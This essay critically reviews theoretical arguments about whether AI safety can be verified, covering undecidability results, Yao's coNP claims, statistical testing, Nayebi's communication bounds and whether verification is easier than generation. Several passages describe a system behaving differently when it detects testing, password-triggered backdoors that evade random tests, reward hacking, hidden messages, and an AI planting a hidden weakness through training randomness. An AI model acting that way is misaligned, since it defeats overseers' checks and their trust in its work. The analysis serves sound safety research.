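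He also raises a problem for anyone who thinks that *no* physical process could feasibly produce a human-level user of language. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced humans. If the task is intractable on the assumption that P differs from NP, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place here. Kosoy accepted the unlikely event as part of her conjecture. The dilemma doesn't affect van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, since evolution didn't work by sampling human behaviour and imitating it, but it does apply if they extend their conclusion to every way of making a human-level mind.

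A claim about learnability can be tested quickly. In a 2020 paper, Bender and Koller argued that no model trained purely on text could correctly complete the words "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 had failed to do. GPT-3, released the same year, could do simple sums. As Guerzhoy observes, either scaling up hadn't yet reached its limit, or a model can learn something like a model of the world from text alone.

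## The view that no test can prove an AI system safe

An algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem given enough time, but no algorithm can solve every instance of an undecidable problem. Several researchers have argued that checking whether an AI system is safe is undecidable. Some conclude that nobody could ever show an advanced AI to be safe, however easy it was to build and however much computing power the testers had.

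### From the halting problem to a safety test

Turing proved by contradiction that no algorithm solves the halting problem. Suppose a program H could determine, for any program and input, whether the program would eventually stop. We could then write a program D that reads the text of another program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text. D runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program.

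To turn this into a result about AI, take any program P and any input x, and build an agent that works as follows:

1. The agent answers its users' requests helpfully, and in spare moments it simulates P running on x, a few steps at a time.
2. If the simulation reaches a point where P stops, the agent deletes all its users' files.

The agent is safe exactly when P never stops on x. We can build the agent without running P, since its code is just P and x with a few lines around them. A perfect safety test could determine from that code whether the agent is safe, and therefore whether P stops on x. Because we can build such an agent for every P and x, the test would solve the halting problem, so no such test exists.

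Watching the agent can show that it is unsafe but can't prove that it is safe. If P stops, someone who runs the agent in isolation for long enough will see it misbehave. If P never stops, the agent will always behave well, but no amount of observation will establish this. For example, P could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Proving that agent safe would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742.

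*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) presents a version closer to Turing's proof. In it, an AI model contains a copy of the safety test and runs it on the model's own code. The model produces a forbidden output if the test passes it and behaves well if the test fails it. This version makes it easy to see that the model must be able to run the test.

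### What Rice's theorem adds

The argument extends beyond deleting files to most other definitions of safety. In 1953 the mathematician H. G. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for all programs whether they have it. What a program computes here means which output, if any, it gives for each input.

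The proof resembles the one above. Suppose that a program that runs forever on every input lacks the property, and let G be a program that has it. (If running forever counts as having the property, the same argument works with the opposite property.) For any P and x, we can construct a new program that first runs P on x and then runs G on the new program's own input. If P stops on x, the new program computes the same thing as G and so has the property. Otherwise, it runs forever on every input and lacks the property. A test for the property could therefore be used to decide whether P stops on x.

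So "never gives dangerous advice" and "always answers truthfully", once defined precisely as properties of a program's outputs, are as undecidable as "never deletes the files". But Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than a thousand lines, or limits on its running time. Running a program for a million steps on a given input shows whether it stops within that limit. Designers can therefore impose rules about how programs are written and how long they run, and check that the rules hold.

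### Those who draw strong conclusions

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made the best-known use of these results in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They imagine a program, HaltHarm, that runs an arbitrary program on an arbitrary input and then harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when the program it runs stops, so nobody can write a general test for harm. They also assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program and that its language would include at least one harmful operation, and they infer that nobody can compute how to contain it. The version published in 2021 calls total containment impossible in principle.

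The definition of containment makes the impossibility result easier to prove than it sounds. A control strategy must both stop the machine from acting when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to act otherwise. A strategy that blocked every harmful action and a few harmless ones would fail this definition, even though most people would want it. The theorem rules out a strategy that makes no mistakes, but not one whose only mistakes are blocking harmless actions.

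The assumption about simulation doesn't complete the argument either, because a particular limit on a machine's behaviour can be easy to prove even when the behaviour is unpredictable in general. Consider a computer that can run any program but whose only outputs are a red lamp and a green lamp. No algorithm can predict in every case which lamp will light, but an engineer can still show from the wiring that the machine will never do anything except light a lamp.

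Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem that we may not know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The same reasoning applies to chess. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it plays better than the world champion, but people found out which chess programs did by playing against them.

The comparison with "busy beavers" is more persuasive as a warning. A busy beaver is a simple machine that eventually stops and writes at least as many symbols as any other stopping machine with the same number of internal states. The five-state record holder, found in 1989, runs for 47,176,870 steps. In 2016 nobody had fully analysed the behaviour of about 40 other five-state machines, and a superintelligence would be far more complicated than any of them. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and confirmed that no five-state machine beats the one from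 1989. Undecidability had not made this impossible, but the confirmation took 35 years even for such small programs.

The Max Planck Society announced the paper's journal publication with a press release titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. That title goes well beyond the theorem, which is about a single algorithm that has to judge every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published a *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which pointed out that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on the safety of future systems.

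In April 2026, ScienceBlog reported a similar claim in *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible*, which covered a PNAS Nexus study by Hector Zenil and his co-authors. Their preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2025), argues that any AI with general intelligence must be able to carry out any computation. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a formal system rich enough to describe such an AI contains true statements that the system can't prove. According to the preprint, the AI will encounter some of these statements and have to rely on rules of thumb, with unpredictable results. Any constraints placed on it will be incomplete too, so no finite set of controls can guarantee alignment.

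The argument works only if some of the unprovable statements are about safety, and Gödel's theorem doesn't show that any are. The computer with two lamps is as general as any AI, but despite incompleteness it can still control only two lamps. ScienceBlog reports that the formal proof reduces the prediction of AI behaviour to the halting problem. Taken literally, that reduction runs in the wrong direction to show that prediction is hard, since many easy problems also reduce to hard ones. The wording may be loose, and the agent that simulates P shows how to do the reduction in the right direction. But even a correct reduction would only rule out a single method that predicts the behaviour of every agent.

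Zenil's group propose accepting misalignment and building many AI agents with different goals that restrain one another. They reason that the chance of all the agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially with their number. If ten agents each have an independent 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. However, the chance that at least one does is 65%, so the other agents have to be able to stop it. Rice's theorem also implies that no general test can establish whether two agents' behaviour will stay suitably different, because that is a property of what they compute. If the lack of a general test makes alignment impossible, it should make reliable diversity impossible too.

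The group's experiments provide no evidence for or against the theorem. In ten ethical debates, open models shifted their opinions more than proprietary ones did. But the open models faced two models instructed to provoke them, while the proprietary models faced one human provocateur, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guardrails.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) also starts from Gödel's theorem, but it defines alignment more narrowly, as processing acceptable prompts and blocking undesirable ones. Like the definition of containment, this requires a system to be right both in what it allows and in what it blocks. A filter that blocked acceptable prompts would count as misaligned even if it let nothing dangerous through.

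### Programs that come with a proof

The usual reply is that nobody needs to judge every program. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent a programmer from writing a loop that counts to ten and proving that it stops. Developers could likewise build only systems whose safety they can prove.

Alexander Bistagne, whose paper *An Uncomputable Alignment Problem* applies undecidability to alignment, largely accepted this point when a reader raised it. He agreed he had shown that *testing* alignment is uncomputable, and wondered whether to change the title. He still hoped that such proofs would persuade regulators to ignore companies that claim they can detect whether an opaque system is aligned. The theorem is a reasonable argument against a company that claims its test works on every possible system, but most companies would claim only that their test works on their own systems.

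Suppose a regulator approves a system only if the developer supplies a computer-checkable proof that it is safe. If the rules of proof are sound, the regulator never approves an unsafe system. This doesn't contradict Turing's or Rice's theorem, because the regulator will also reject some safe systems, whatever sound rules it uses. If every safe agent had a proof, we could run any P-simulating agent in isolation while searching through all possible proofs. Eventually we would either see the agent misbehave or find a proof that it never will, which would solve the halting problem. So some safe agents have no proof of their safety, but developers can choose not to build them.

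Melo and colleagues develop this idea by starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, along with ways of combining them that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. For example, an image classifier should output its confidence that a picture shows a cat as a number between 0 and 1. A neural network might return 1.3, but if the last step replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0, the result is always in range, and proving this doesn't require understanding the network.

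Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. They accepted that engineers verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but thought the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. To help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, they argued, it would have to be written in a language that can express any computation, and take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because people write simple, provable programs in such languages every day. The point about usefulness is much stronger, because nobody has shown how to build a system that could deal with an epidemic and also comes with a proof that it is safe. But whether the restrictions would make a system useless is a judgement about engineering, which computability theory doesn't settle.

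The reply also works less well for the way companies build AI now. Training searches an enormous number of possible networks for one that performs well, and developers then test the one it finds. That network doesn't come with a proof that it is safe, so the developer is much like someone judging a stranger's program. But an ordinary neural network always stops, so it isn't an *arbitrary* program.

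### Machines that always halt

A standard neural network turns an input into an output through a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If the input has *L* bits, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, and a tester could in principle try them all. Whether the network ever produces an unsafe output is therefore decidable, given a precise rule for judging each output.

Testing every possible prompt is not yet practical. A 40-character prompt, at eight bits per character, has 320 bits, which gives about 10⁹⁶ possible prompts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest using a judge program to check each output as the system produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless default answer instead. This works for any model that is certain to stop, provided the judge also stops.

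The guarantee can fail if the system contains a loop that may never end. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it produces an end marker. Nothing ensures that it ever will, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds a second loop, and if that loop has no limit, the judge may never receive a finished output to examine. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They also suggest keeping the number of final states small, perhaps 32, so that human experts can study each one.

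Melo and colleagues mention a softer alternative, a penalty for running too long that is larger than any reward the system could gain. This is weaker than a counter because a trained system may not have learned the objective its designers gave it, which is the problem they set out to address.

These designs have several drawbacks. A system with a step limit can't finish a computation that needs more steps, and it can't run indefinitely to manage a power grid, for example. Its operators could restart it every day, but that would put it inside a loop again. Each day's run might pass the judge yet leave behind notes that cause a later run to go wrong, so a proof would have to cover the whole sequence of runs. The judge also uses extra computing time, and the default answers make the system less useful.

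Most importantly, somebody has to write the judge. A program can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but no one has written one that recognises every harmful plan from its text. Melo and colleagues call writing the judge the main practical difficulty. They also say that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make any system aligned.

Every real computer belongs to the decidable class, because its memory is finite. A machine with *M* bits of memory has 2^*M* possible states, so if it runs by itself for longer than 2^*M* steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. The argument about a model that contains its own test also fails if the tester's computer is too large for the model to imitate. None of this helps much in practice, since even a million bits of memory, a tiny amount, allow about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ states. The real obstacle to checking an actual machine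 is therefore the time the check would take, not undecidability.

### What "The Alignment Trap" proves

According to the plain-language summary of *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), checking whether an AI's error rate is below "any practical safety threshold", such as one error in a million, is coNP-complete. coNP-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for the class coNP, and a fast method for any coNP-complete problem would show that P equals NP.

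In the formal version, a "policy" is a program that gives an output for each input, and its error rate is the share of inputs for which the output is unsafe. Yao starts from Tautology, the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true whatever values its variables take. Given a formula with *m* variables, he builds a policy that reads *m* bits as values for the variables and gives a safe output if the formula is true for those values and an unsafe output otherwise. If the formula is always true, the error rate is zero. If it isn't, the output is unsafe for at least one of the 2^*m* inputs, so the error rate is at least 1/2^*m*. A test that can tell whether the rate is below some threshold smaller than 1/2^*m* therefore solves Tautology.

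This reduction is correct, but the threshold has to be smaller than 1/2^*m*, where *m* is the number of variables. A threshold of one in a million allows at most 19 variables, and a laptop can try all 524,288 possible inputs almost instantly. With 100 variables, the proof covers only thresholds below about one in 10³⁰. So the theorem doesn't support the summary's wording about one error in a million.

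Yao also writes that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. The theorem implies the opposite, because 1/2^*m* shrinks as *m* grows, so any fixed tolerance eventually falls outside the region the proof covers. To stay inside it, the tolerance society demands would have to shrink exponentially with *m*. Yao argues that society will demand ever lower error rates from more capable systems, but his proof shows only that the required rate approaches zero, not how quickly.

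The claim that the problem belongs to coNP also fails when the allowed error rate is one in a million. Yao argues that a single unsafe input proves that a policy has failed the test. But with 100-bit inputs, a policy could be unsafe on a trillion trillion of them and still stay below that rate, so one unsafe input doesn't prove that it has failed. Theorists believe that exact counting problems of this kind lie outside coNP.

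A different construction does show that exact checking is hard at almost the same threshold. The policy has 20 extra input bits, which divide its inputs into 1,048,576 equal blocks. It is unsafe on every input in one block, unsafe in a second block wherever the formula is false, and safe everywhere else. Its error rate is exactly 1 in 1,048,576 if the formula is always true, and higher if it isn't. A test of whether the error rate is at most 1 in 1,048,576 would therefore solve Tautology for formulas of any size.

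The summary is right that an exact check can be intractable, although the proof offered for it doesn't show this. But the difficulty comes from a policy whose error rate is right at the threshold, where the tester has to detect a difference of perhaps one input in 10³⁶. Safety engineers don't need that precision. A test that reliably rejects systems well above the threshold and passes those well below it would be enough.

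Another of Yao's theorems describes a policy with a secret key that makes it act catastrophically on about half of all inputs, in a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key. Yao claims that verifying such a policy takes exponential time, partly because finding a bad input would take that long. But a tester who tries 20 random inputs has only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing the problem.

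The paper's claims about the rarity of safe systems have similar problems. One claim uses *m* for the number of inputs but counts functions as if *m* were the number of bits. Ten inputs allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of safe and unsafe outputs, not the 2¹⁰²⁴ in the paper. Another claim is that robustly safe networks have "measure zero", which would mean that a randomly chosen network has no chance of being safe. But when Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random to illustrate this rarity, 186 of them (0.372%) met his safety threshold.

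### Three million random trials

Random testing gives an answer about one error in a million without solving Tautology. Suppose a system's true error rate is at least one in a million, and testers run *n* independent trials. The probability that they see no errors is at most

(1 − 0.000001)^*n*.

This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3 million. So if 3 million trials produce no errors, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, meaning that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The 95% is not the probability that the system is safe, which also depends on what the testers knew beforehand.

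The number of trials depends on the threshold and the confidence level, but not on the size of the system or the length of its inputs. For 99.9% confidence, the testers would need about 6.9 million trials. The table shows how well the 3-million-trial test separates good systems from bad ones.

| True error rate | Chance of passing 3 million trials |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
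| 2 in a million | 0.25% |
| 1 in a million | 5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 74% |
| 1 in 100 million | 97% |

The test can't distinguish rates that are very close together, so it doesn't contradict the hardness of exact checking. It supports a statistical claim rather than a proof, so it doesn't contradict Turing's and Rice's theorems either.

The main weakness of testing by sampling is that the trials have to resemble use. The agent that simulates P would pass 3 million trials if P were still running when they ended, because sampling more requests doesn't sample later dates. The testers also have to recognise errors, and the system must not change after the test or behave differently because it detects that it is being tested.

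Attackers can also make the inputs a system receives in use differ from its test inputs. Suppose a system misbehaves only when it sees a particular 100-bit password. Random tests would almost never include the password, and the measured error rate would be accurate for ordinary users, but someone who knew the password could make the system fail every time. Yao argues that a capable, misaligned AI would seek out such rare cases, so worst-case guarantees matter more for AI than for ordinary software. This is the strongest part of his argument, and it doesn't depend on coNP-completeness. But it assumes that the system is already misaligned, and it shows only that random testing can miss the problem, not that every other kind of check would.

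Even an accurately measured error rate may be too high. A system that handles a billion requests a day with one error in a million would fail about a thousand times daily. That might be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for failures that kill people. If a single failure would be a catastrophe, and the system will handle a trillion requests over its lifetime, keeping the total risk to 1% requires an error rate of about one in 100 trillion. Testing for that rate at 95% confidence would take 300 trillion error-free trials. Nobody could run that many realistic trials of a complicated task, so assurance would have to come largely from the system's design or from limits on what it can affect.

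## The view that alignment has a minimum cost that can be calculated

The undecidability arguments are about checking a system that already exists. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) how much people and AI systems have to tell one another before they can be aligned. He treats alignment as a conversation that ends when everyone gives nearly the same answers, and sets out to prove a minimum length for that conversation in the worst case. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". The paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a leading AI conference.

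### Counting bits

Communication complexity, the theory behind his result, measures how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the input. It doesn't count the computation each person does, so a lower bound applies to a superintelligence as much as to anyone else.

Suppose two people each have a list of *n* yes-or-no answers. They can find out whether the total number of yeses is even by sending one bit each, but they have to exchange at least *n* bits to find out for certain whether their lists are identical. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, so if they always exchanged fewer than *n* bits, there would be two different lists *x* and *y* that led to the same conversation when both people held *x* as when both held *y*. That conversation would also occur if one person held *x* and the other *y*, and they would wrongly conclude that their lists matched.

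This changes if the two people accept a small chance of error. They can use shared random numbers to pick 20 random subsets of the questions, then compare whether their lists have an odd or even number of yeses in each. When the lists differ, each comparison has a one-in-two chance of revealing it, so all 20 miss the difference about once in a million times. The error rate is the same whether the lists have a hundred entries or a billion.

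### What counts as agreement

In Nayebi's model, *N* agents, some human and some AI, face *M* tasks. Each task has *D* possible states of the world and an objective, which gives every state a score from 0 to 1. Each agent starts with a prior, which assigns each state a probability, and private knowledge that rules some states out. Its estimate is the average score of the states it still considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. A message is a number from 0 to 1, such as the sender's current estimate. The other agents then rule out any state in which the sender would have sent a different number.

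For example, suppose Alice and her AI assistant, Rob, have to judge whether to email a file. Alice knows whether the recipient is a client or a colleague, and Rob knows whether the file is confidential. Sending a confidential file to a client scores 0, and everything else scores 1. Both initially treat the four combinations as equally likely. In fact the recipient is a client and the file is confidential. Alice announces her estimate of the score for sending the file, 0.5. Rob infers that the recipient is a client, since otherwise she would have said 1, and his estimate falls from 0.5 to 0. He announces 0, and Alice's estimate falls to 0 too.

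The agents succeed if, for every task *j* and every pair of agents *i* and *k*, their final estimates *E* satisfy

Pr(|*E*ᵢⱼ − *E*ₖⱼ| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for instance, any two agents' estimates must end up within 0.05 of each other in more than 99% of cases. Alice and Rob both started with an estimate of 0.5, but this would not have been enough, because their estimates would have differed if the file had not been confidential.

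The model extends Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two rational agents have the same prior, and each one's estimate is common knowledge between them, the estimates must be equal. In 2005 Aaronson showed that two agents with the same prior can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²), however many states there are. In an extended version of the paper, Nayebi (2025) objects that an AI won't share a prior with every person it works with, so he drops that assumption. He also argues that the model covers earlier proposals, such as debate between AI systems.

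### The lower bound

The published theorem is that there exist objectives, state spaces and priors for which any method of reaching agreement must exchange

Ω(*M N*² log(1/ε)) bits.

The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed multiple of", and the theorem doesn't give the multiple. If we take it to be 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the formula gives these figures:

| Objectives *M* | Agents *N* | Error ε | Bits |
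|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 1/1,024 | 40,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 1/1,024 | 80,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/2,048 | 11,000 |

The proof gives each agent a private random number from a range of size 2ⁿ, and the score is the sum of the numbers divided by 2ⁿ⁺¹. With two agents, each bit one sends can at best halve the other's uncertainty, so getting within ε takes roughly log(1/ε) bits. Each task uses new, unrelated numbers, so *M* tasks take *M* times as many bits. Nayebi then observes that each of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs of agents faces the two-agent problem, and adds up the bits required for all the pairs.

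That last step fails, at least in the July 2025 version of the proof, because agents in the model broadcast their messages. If ten agents want their estimates to be within 1/1,024 of one another, each can announce which of 512 equal parts of the range contains its number, which takes nine bits. Any two estimates then differ by at most 1/1,024, and only because each agent knows its own number exactly. The total is 90 bits, whereas adding up the 45 pairs gives about 405. Doubling the number of agents would double the bits needed, but the sum over pairs would roughly quadruple.

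With more than two agents, the scores in the proof also go above 1, the maximum the model allows. Nayebi notes that any objective can be rescaled to fit, but here rescaling turns the sum into an average. With 1,000 agents, one agent's number changes the average by at most 0.001, so any two agents already agree to within 0.001 before anyone sends a message.

Some other example may still establish the *N*² bound. No detailed critique of the proof seems to have been published. The factor *M* doesn't have these problems, since it appears even with two agents, and the claim about human values depends mainly on *M*.

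### The algorithms and the size of the task space

Agreement is always possible in the model, and Nayebi gives a procedure for reaching it. For each task, the agents exchange messages until a single shared prior could explain all their beliefs. They then adopt that prior and use Aaronson's method. If they have unlimited computing power, the number of messages is at most a fixed multiple of

*M N*² *D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²).

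The same formula holds if the agents can say only "high", "medium" or "low". Nayebi says that, for a broad class of methods, the upper and lower bounds match closely up to polynomial terms, but those terms can be enormous. With ten objectives, ten agents, 1,000 states and tolerances of 0.1, the first term is a million and the second is 100 trillion, while the general lower bound is about 3,300 bits.

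The first term is proportional to *D*, the number of possible situations, which doubles with each yes-or-no fact that affects the task. With 20 such facts, *D* is about a million, and with 100 it is about 10³⁰. Nayebi proves a lower bound that also grows with *D*, but only for agents that first establish a shared prior and whose messages change beliefs gradually. Suppose Alice thinks that each of 1,001 states is 1.22 times as likely as the one before, while Rob thinks the reverse, and no single bit can more than double or halve the relative likelihood of two states. By Nayebi's argument, they need at least 290 bits to reach a shared prior. But they may not need a shared prior, because two people can agree that a file shouldn't be sent while disagreeing about a thousand facts that don't affect that decision.

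For agents that have limited computing power and must estimate one another's beliefs by random sampling, Nayebi proves an upper bound on the procedure's running time that is exponential in *D*, *M* and *N*. Even with two agents, a shared prior, one task and tolerances of one half, the bound is a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits if the agents must also closely imitate ideal reasoners. He compares it with the number of atoms in the universe, which has 80 digits. The bound is not evidence that agreement is hard, because it only guarantees that the procedure will finish within that many steps. This procedure or another may finish far sooner.

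Nayebi also proves an exponential *lower* bound for agents that rely on this kind of sampling. Suppose Alice gives a disastrous state a tiny probability and Rob gives it zero. If their priors differ by ν, they may need about 1/ν samples to notice the difference. In Nayebi's example, ν shrinks exponentially as *D* grows, and with 100 states they would need about 10⁴³ samples.

However, priors this close give almost the same average score to any objective with values between 0 and 1. The difference matters to the agreement test only if the tolerances are exponentially small too, much as Yao's theorem required an exponentially small error rate. Nayebi is concerned that the rare states may be the dangerous ones, and says the framework can model rare events. He concludes that "reward hacking", in which a system scores well by doing something its designers didn't want, is "globally inevitable"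 when there are many states. The theorem is another reason not to rely on random sampling to find dangerous states, but it doesn't show that a system will reach or exploit them.

### From many objectives to "all human values"

By the standards of complexity theory, an amount of communication proportional to *M* is low. If we again ignore the unknown multiple, one person and one AI with a million separate objectives and an error of 0.01 need about 6.6 million bits. A person who answered a yes-or-no question every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take a little over three years to provide them. That is a lot of work, but it isn't intractable in the technical sense. The paper's own example has five objectives (helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy), for which the same calculation gives 33 bits.

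The cost is exponential only if the number of objectives is also exponential. Nayebi's example is a task in which every state has its own objective, and in his discussion he limits the claim to an "exponentially large or high-entropy" set of values, which roughly means a set that has no short summary. His 2025 abstract made the broader claim that encoding all human values "inevitably leads to misalignment", but those words are not in the published version.

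The theorem doesn't show that human values form such a set. A person's brain has to store or work out their values, and no brain could hold 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated ones. People's values are also related to one another. Someone who learns that Alice hates being deceived can predict her views on fraud, false advertising and rigged elections, but in the proof, learning about one objective reveals nothing about the next.

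Shared structure can greatly reduce the communication needed for agreement. Suppose 1,000 objectives are all weighted averages of the same ten numbers, and everyone knows the weights. Two agents who settle those ten numbers to within 1/1,024 agree on all 1,000 objectives to within 1/1,024. That takes about 100 bits, compared with 10,000 for 1,000 unrelated objectives. Nayebi recommends looking for compression of this kind, so he doesn't deny that it may exist. We therefore can't determine from the theorem whether human values are intractable, because that depends on how far they can be compressed.

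Some of the information may also be available already, because a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone asks it to judge an email. The lower bound still holds, since people supplied those bits when they wrote the text, but developers don't have to collect them all again by questioning people.

### Whether alignment is agreement

The claim about human values also assumes that alignment requires agreement in Nayebi's sense. His criterion covers every pair of agents, including pairs of humans. With 100 people and one AI, there are 5,050 pairs, but only 100 of them include the AI. Leaving out the other pairs would still require people to agree with each other, because if the AI is within ε of every person, any two people are within 2ε of each other. The model therefore doesn't cover an AI that serves people who keep disagreeing, for instance by following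 each user's instructions or the result of a vote.

Everyone in the model also uses the same scores, so Alice and Rob may disagree about whether a confidential file would be leaked, but never about whether leaking it is bad. To represent a difference in values, we would have to treat what each person wants as a fact about the world. The objective could then be how strongly Alice would approve of an action, which she knows and Rob has to find out.

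Even perfect agreement on that objective wouldn't make Rob safe, because an AI that knew exactly what Alice wanted and ignored it would pass the test. Nayebi points out that an objective can cover whether an action is the best one, so agents can agree on what to do as well as on how good things are, but Rob could agree on the best action and still not take it.

Safety also does not always require broad agreement between an AI system and its users. A translation program does not need to share its users' views on euthanasia. An assistant that asks before doing anything irreversible needs to agree with its user about what is irreversible, but not about everything the user cares about.

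Nayebi defends the model as a best case. Its agents are rational and cooperative and communicate without noise, so he argues that anything hard for them will be at least as hard in practice. But the lower bounds also use the hardest objectives and priors he could construct, and real objectives may be much easier.

### What Nayebi recommends

Nayebi calls his own conclusion "cautious optimism". He thinks alignment is tractable in principle if people limit the objectives and use the structure of the task. He advises developers to seek consensus on a small set of values instead of trying to specify everything at once. In a follow-up paper, he proposes such a set for corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. This is a more promising response to disagreement than a complete list of values, since people who disagree about ethics may still agree that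 they want to be able to stop the system.

His second recommendation is to concentrate oversight on situations where failure would do the most harm. Testers would search for bad cases and set separate error tolerances for each dangerous area, instead of sampling everything evenly. Nayebi repeated both recommendations in a talk in June 2026. Neither depends much on the exact bounds. A tester with limited time should look hardest where mistakes are worst, whether the amount of testing needed to cover everything is exponential or merely large.

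He also suggests that the bounds could help regulators set thresholds, such as a minimum amount of human oversight for each safety-critical task. The bounds aren't precise enough for that yet. A regulator would need to know how many independent objectives a task involves, how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are, and the constant factor that Ω notation leaves out. With ten objectives and ten agents, the regulator would also have to choose a requirement between a few thousand bits and 100 trillion messages.

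## The view that checking is easier than doing, so humans can oversee AI

Nayebi asked how much people would have to tell an AI system before it could act for them. A more hopeful approach is to say less in advance and judge the system's work afterwards. Someone who couldn't design a phone can still tell which of two phones is better. If advanced AI's work is also easier to judge than to do, people could oversee machines more capable than themselves. Complexity theorists study a formal counterpart of this idea, the difference between P and NP. AI debate, one proposal for this kind of oversight, began as a loose comparison with complexity classes, and researchers have since turned parts of it into theorems.

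### Leike's case

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, set out his plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research, and have people evaluate its output with the help of other AI systems. One of his five reasons for optimism was that evaluation is easier than generation, which he called "a very general principle".

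His first example was formal. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, which would mean that many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find. His other examples came from ordinary life. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and employers judge their staff in far less time than the staff spend working. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei makes the same point about reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems using scores. His examples include sudoku puzzles and the code behind Instagram, which took engineers years to write although anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

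Leike's most relevant example was peer review at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and its reviewers about 12 hours to assess. When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions, but they would have agreed on 62.5% if each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Two committees can also agree because they share a blind spot. The figure shows that reviewers detect something in a small fraction of the time it takes to write a paper, but not that they detect the flaws that matter most.

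Leike himself listed exceptions to the claim that checking is easier than doing. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising an encrypted one. He thought the evidence strongly suggested, but did not prove, that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do. He added that if it isn't, human researchers are in trouble too, because nobody could recognise a correct solution when a colleague found one. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

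### What NP guarantees

Every yes-answer to a problem in NP has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that makes the answer quick to check. This guarantee applies only to precisely defined problems, and nobody has defined "is this good alignment research?" in that way. It also covers only yes-answers, so there may be no short proof that a formula is *not* satisfiable. Many safety questions have this second form because they are about whether something is absent. If a plan contains a harmful step that is easy to recognise, the step itself is a short certificate, but if the plan contains no harmful step, an honest planner may have no short way to show that. A commenter on a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth made this point about hidden messages, writing that checking that a plan doesn't contain one is "more co-NPish than NP-ish".

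### Wentworth's counterexample

Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the appeal to NP is close to circular, because P ≠ NP supports the principle only for problems in NP, which are by definition easy to verify.

His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that halts, although the halting problem is undecidable. Commenters suggested simpler cases. You can make a semiprime, a number with exactly two prime factors, by multiplying two primes, but no one knows a fast way to tell whether a large number is a semiprime without being given the factors.

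Several commenters replied that Wentworth had compared two different tasks. For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking can't be harder than answering, because a checker can always ignore the evidence and work out the answer again. But Wentworth's generator chooses its own program, and can choose an easy one, while his verifier must handle any program without supporting evidence. Verification becomes easy again if the verifier may demand a proof that the program halts and reject any program whose proof is missing or too hard to follow. Similarly, the maker of a semiprime can give the verifier its two factors.

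The example doesn't show that delegation fails, since a manager can refuse work that is hard to check. One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone brings a pile that is over six inches by only a millionth of an inch, you can ask for a taller pile instead of getting a better ruler.

This works less well when the person or system doing the work is trying to deceive the checker. A reply defending Wentworth pointed out that such an adversary looks for cases that the checker will wrongly find obvious, so the checker won't know to send them back. It added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. In Leike's example, an AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it.

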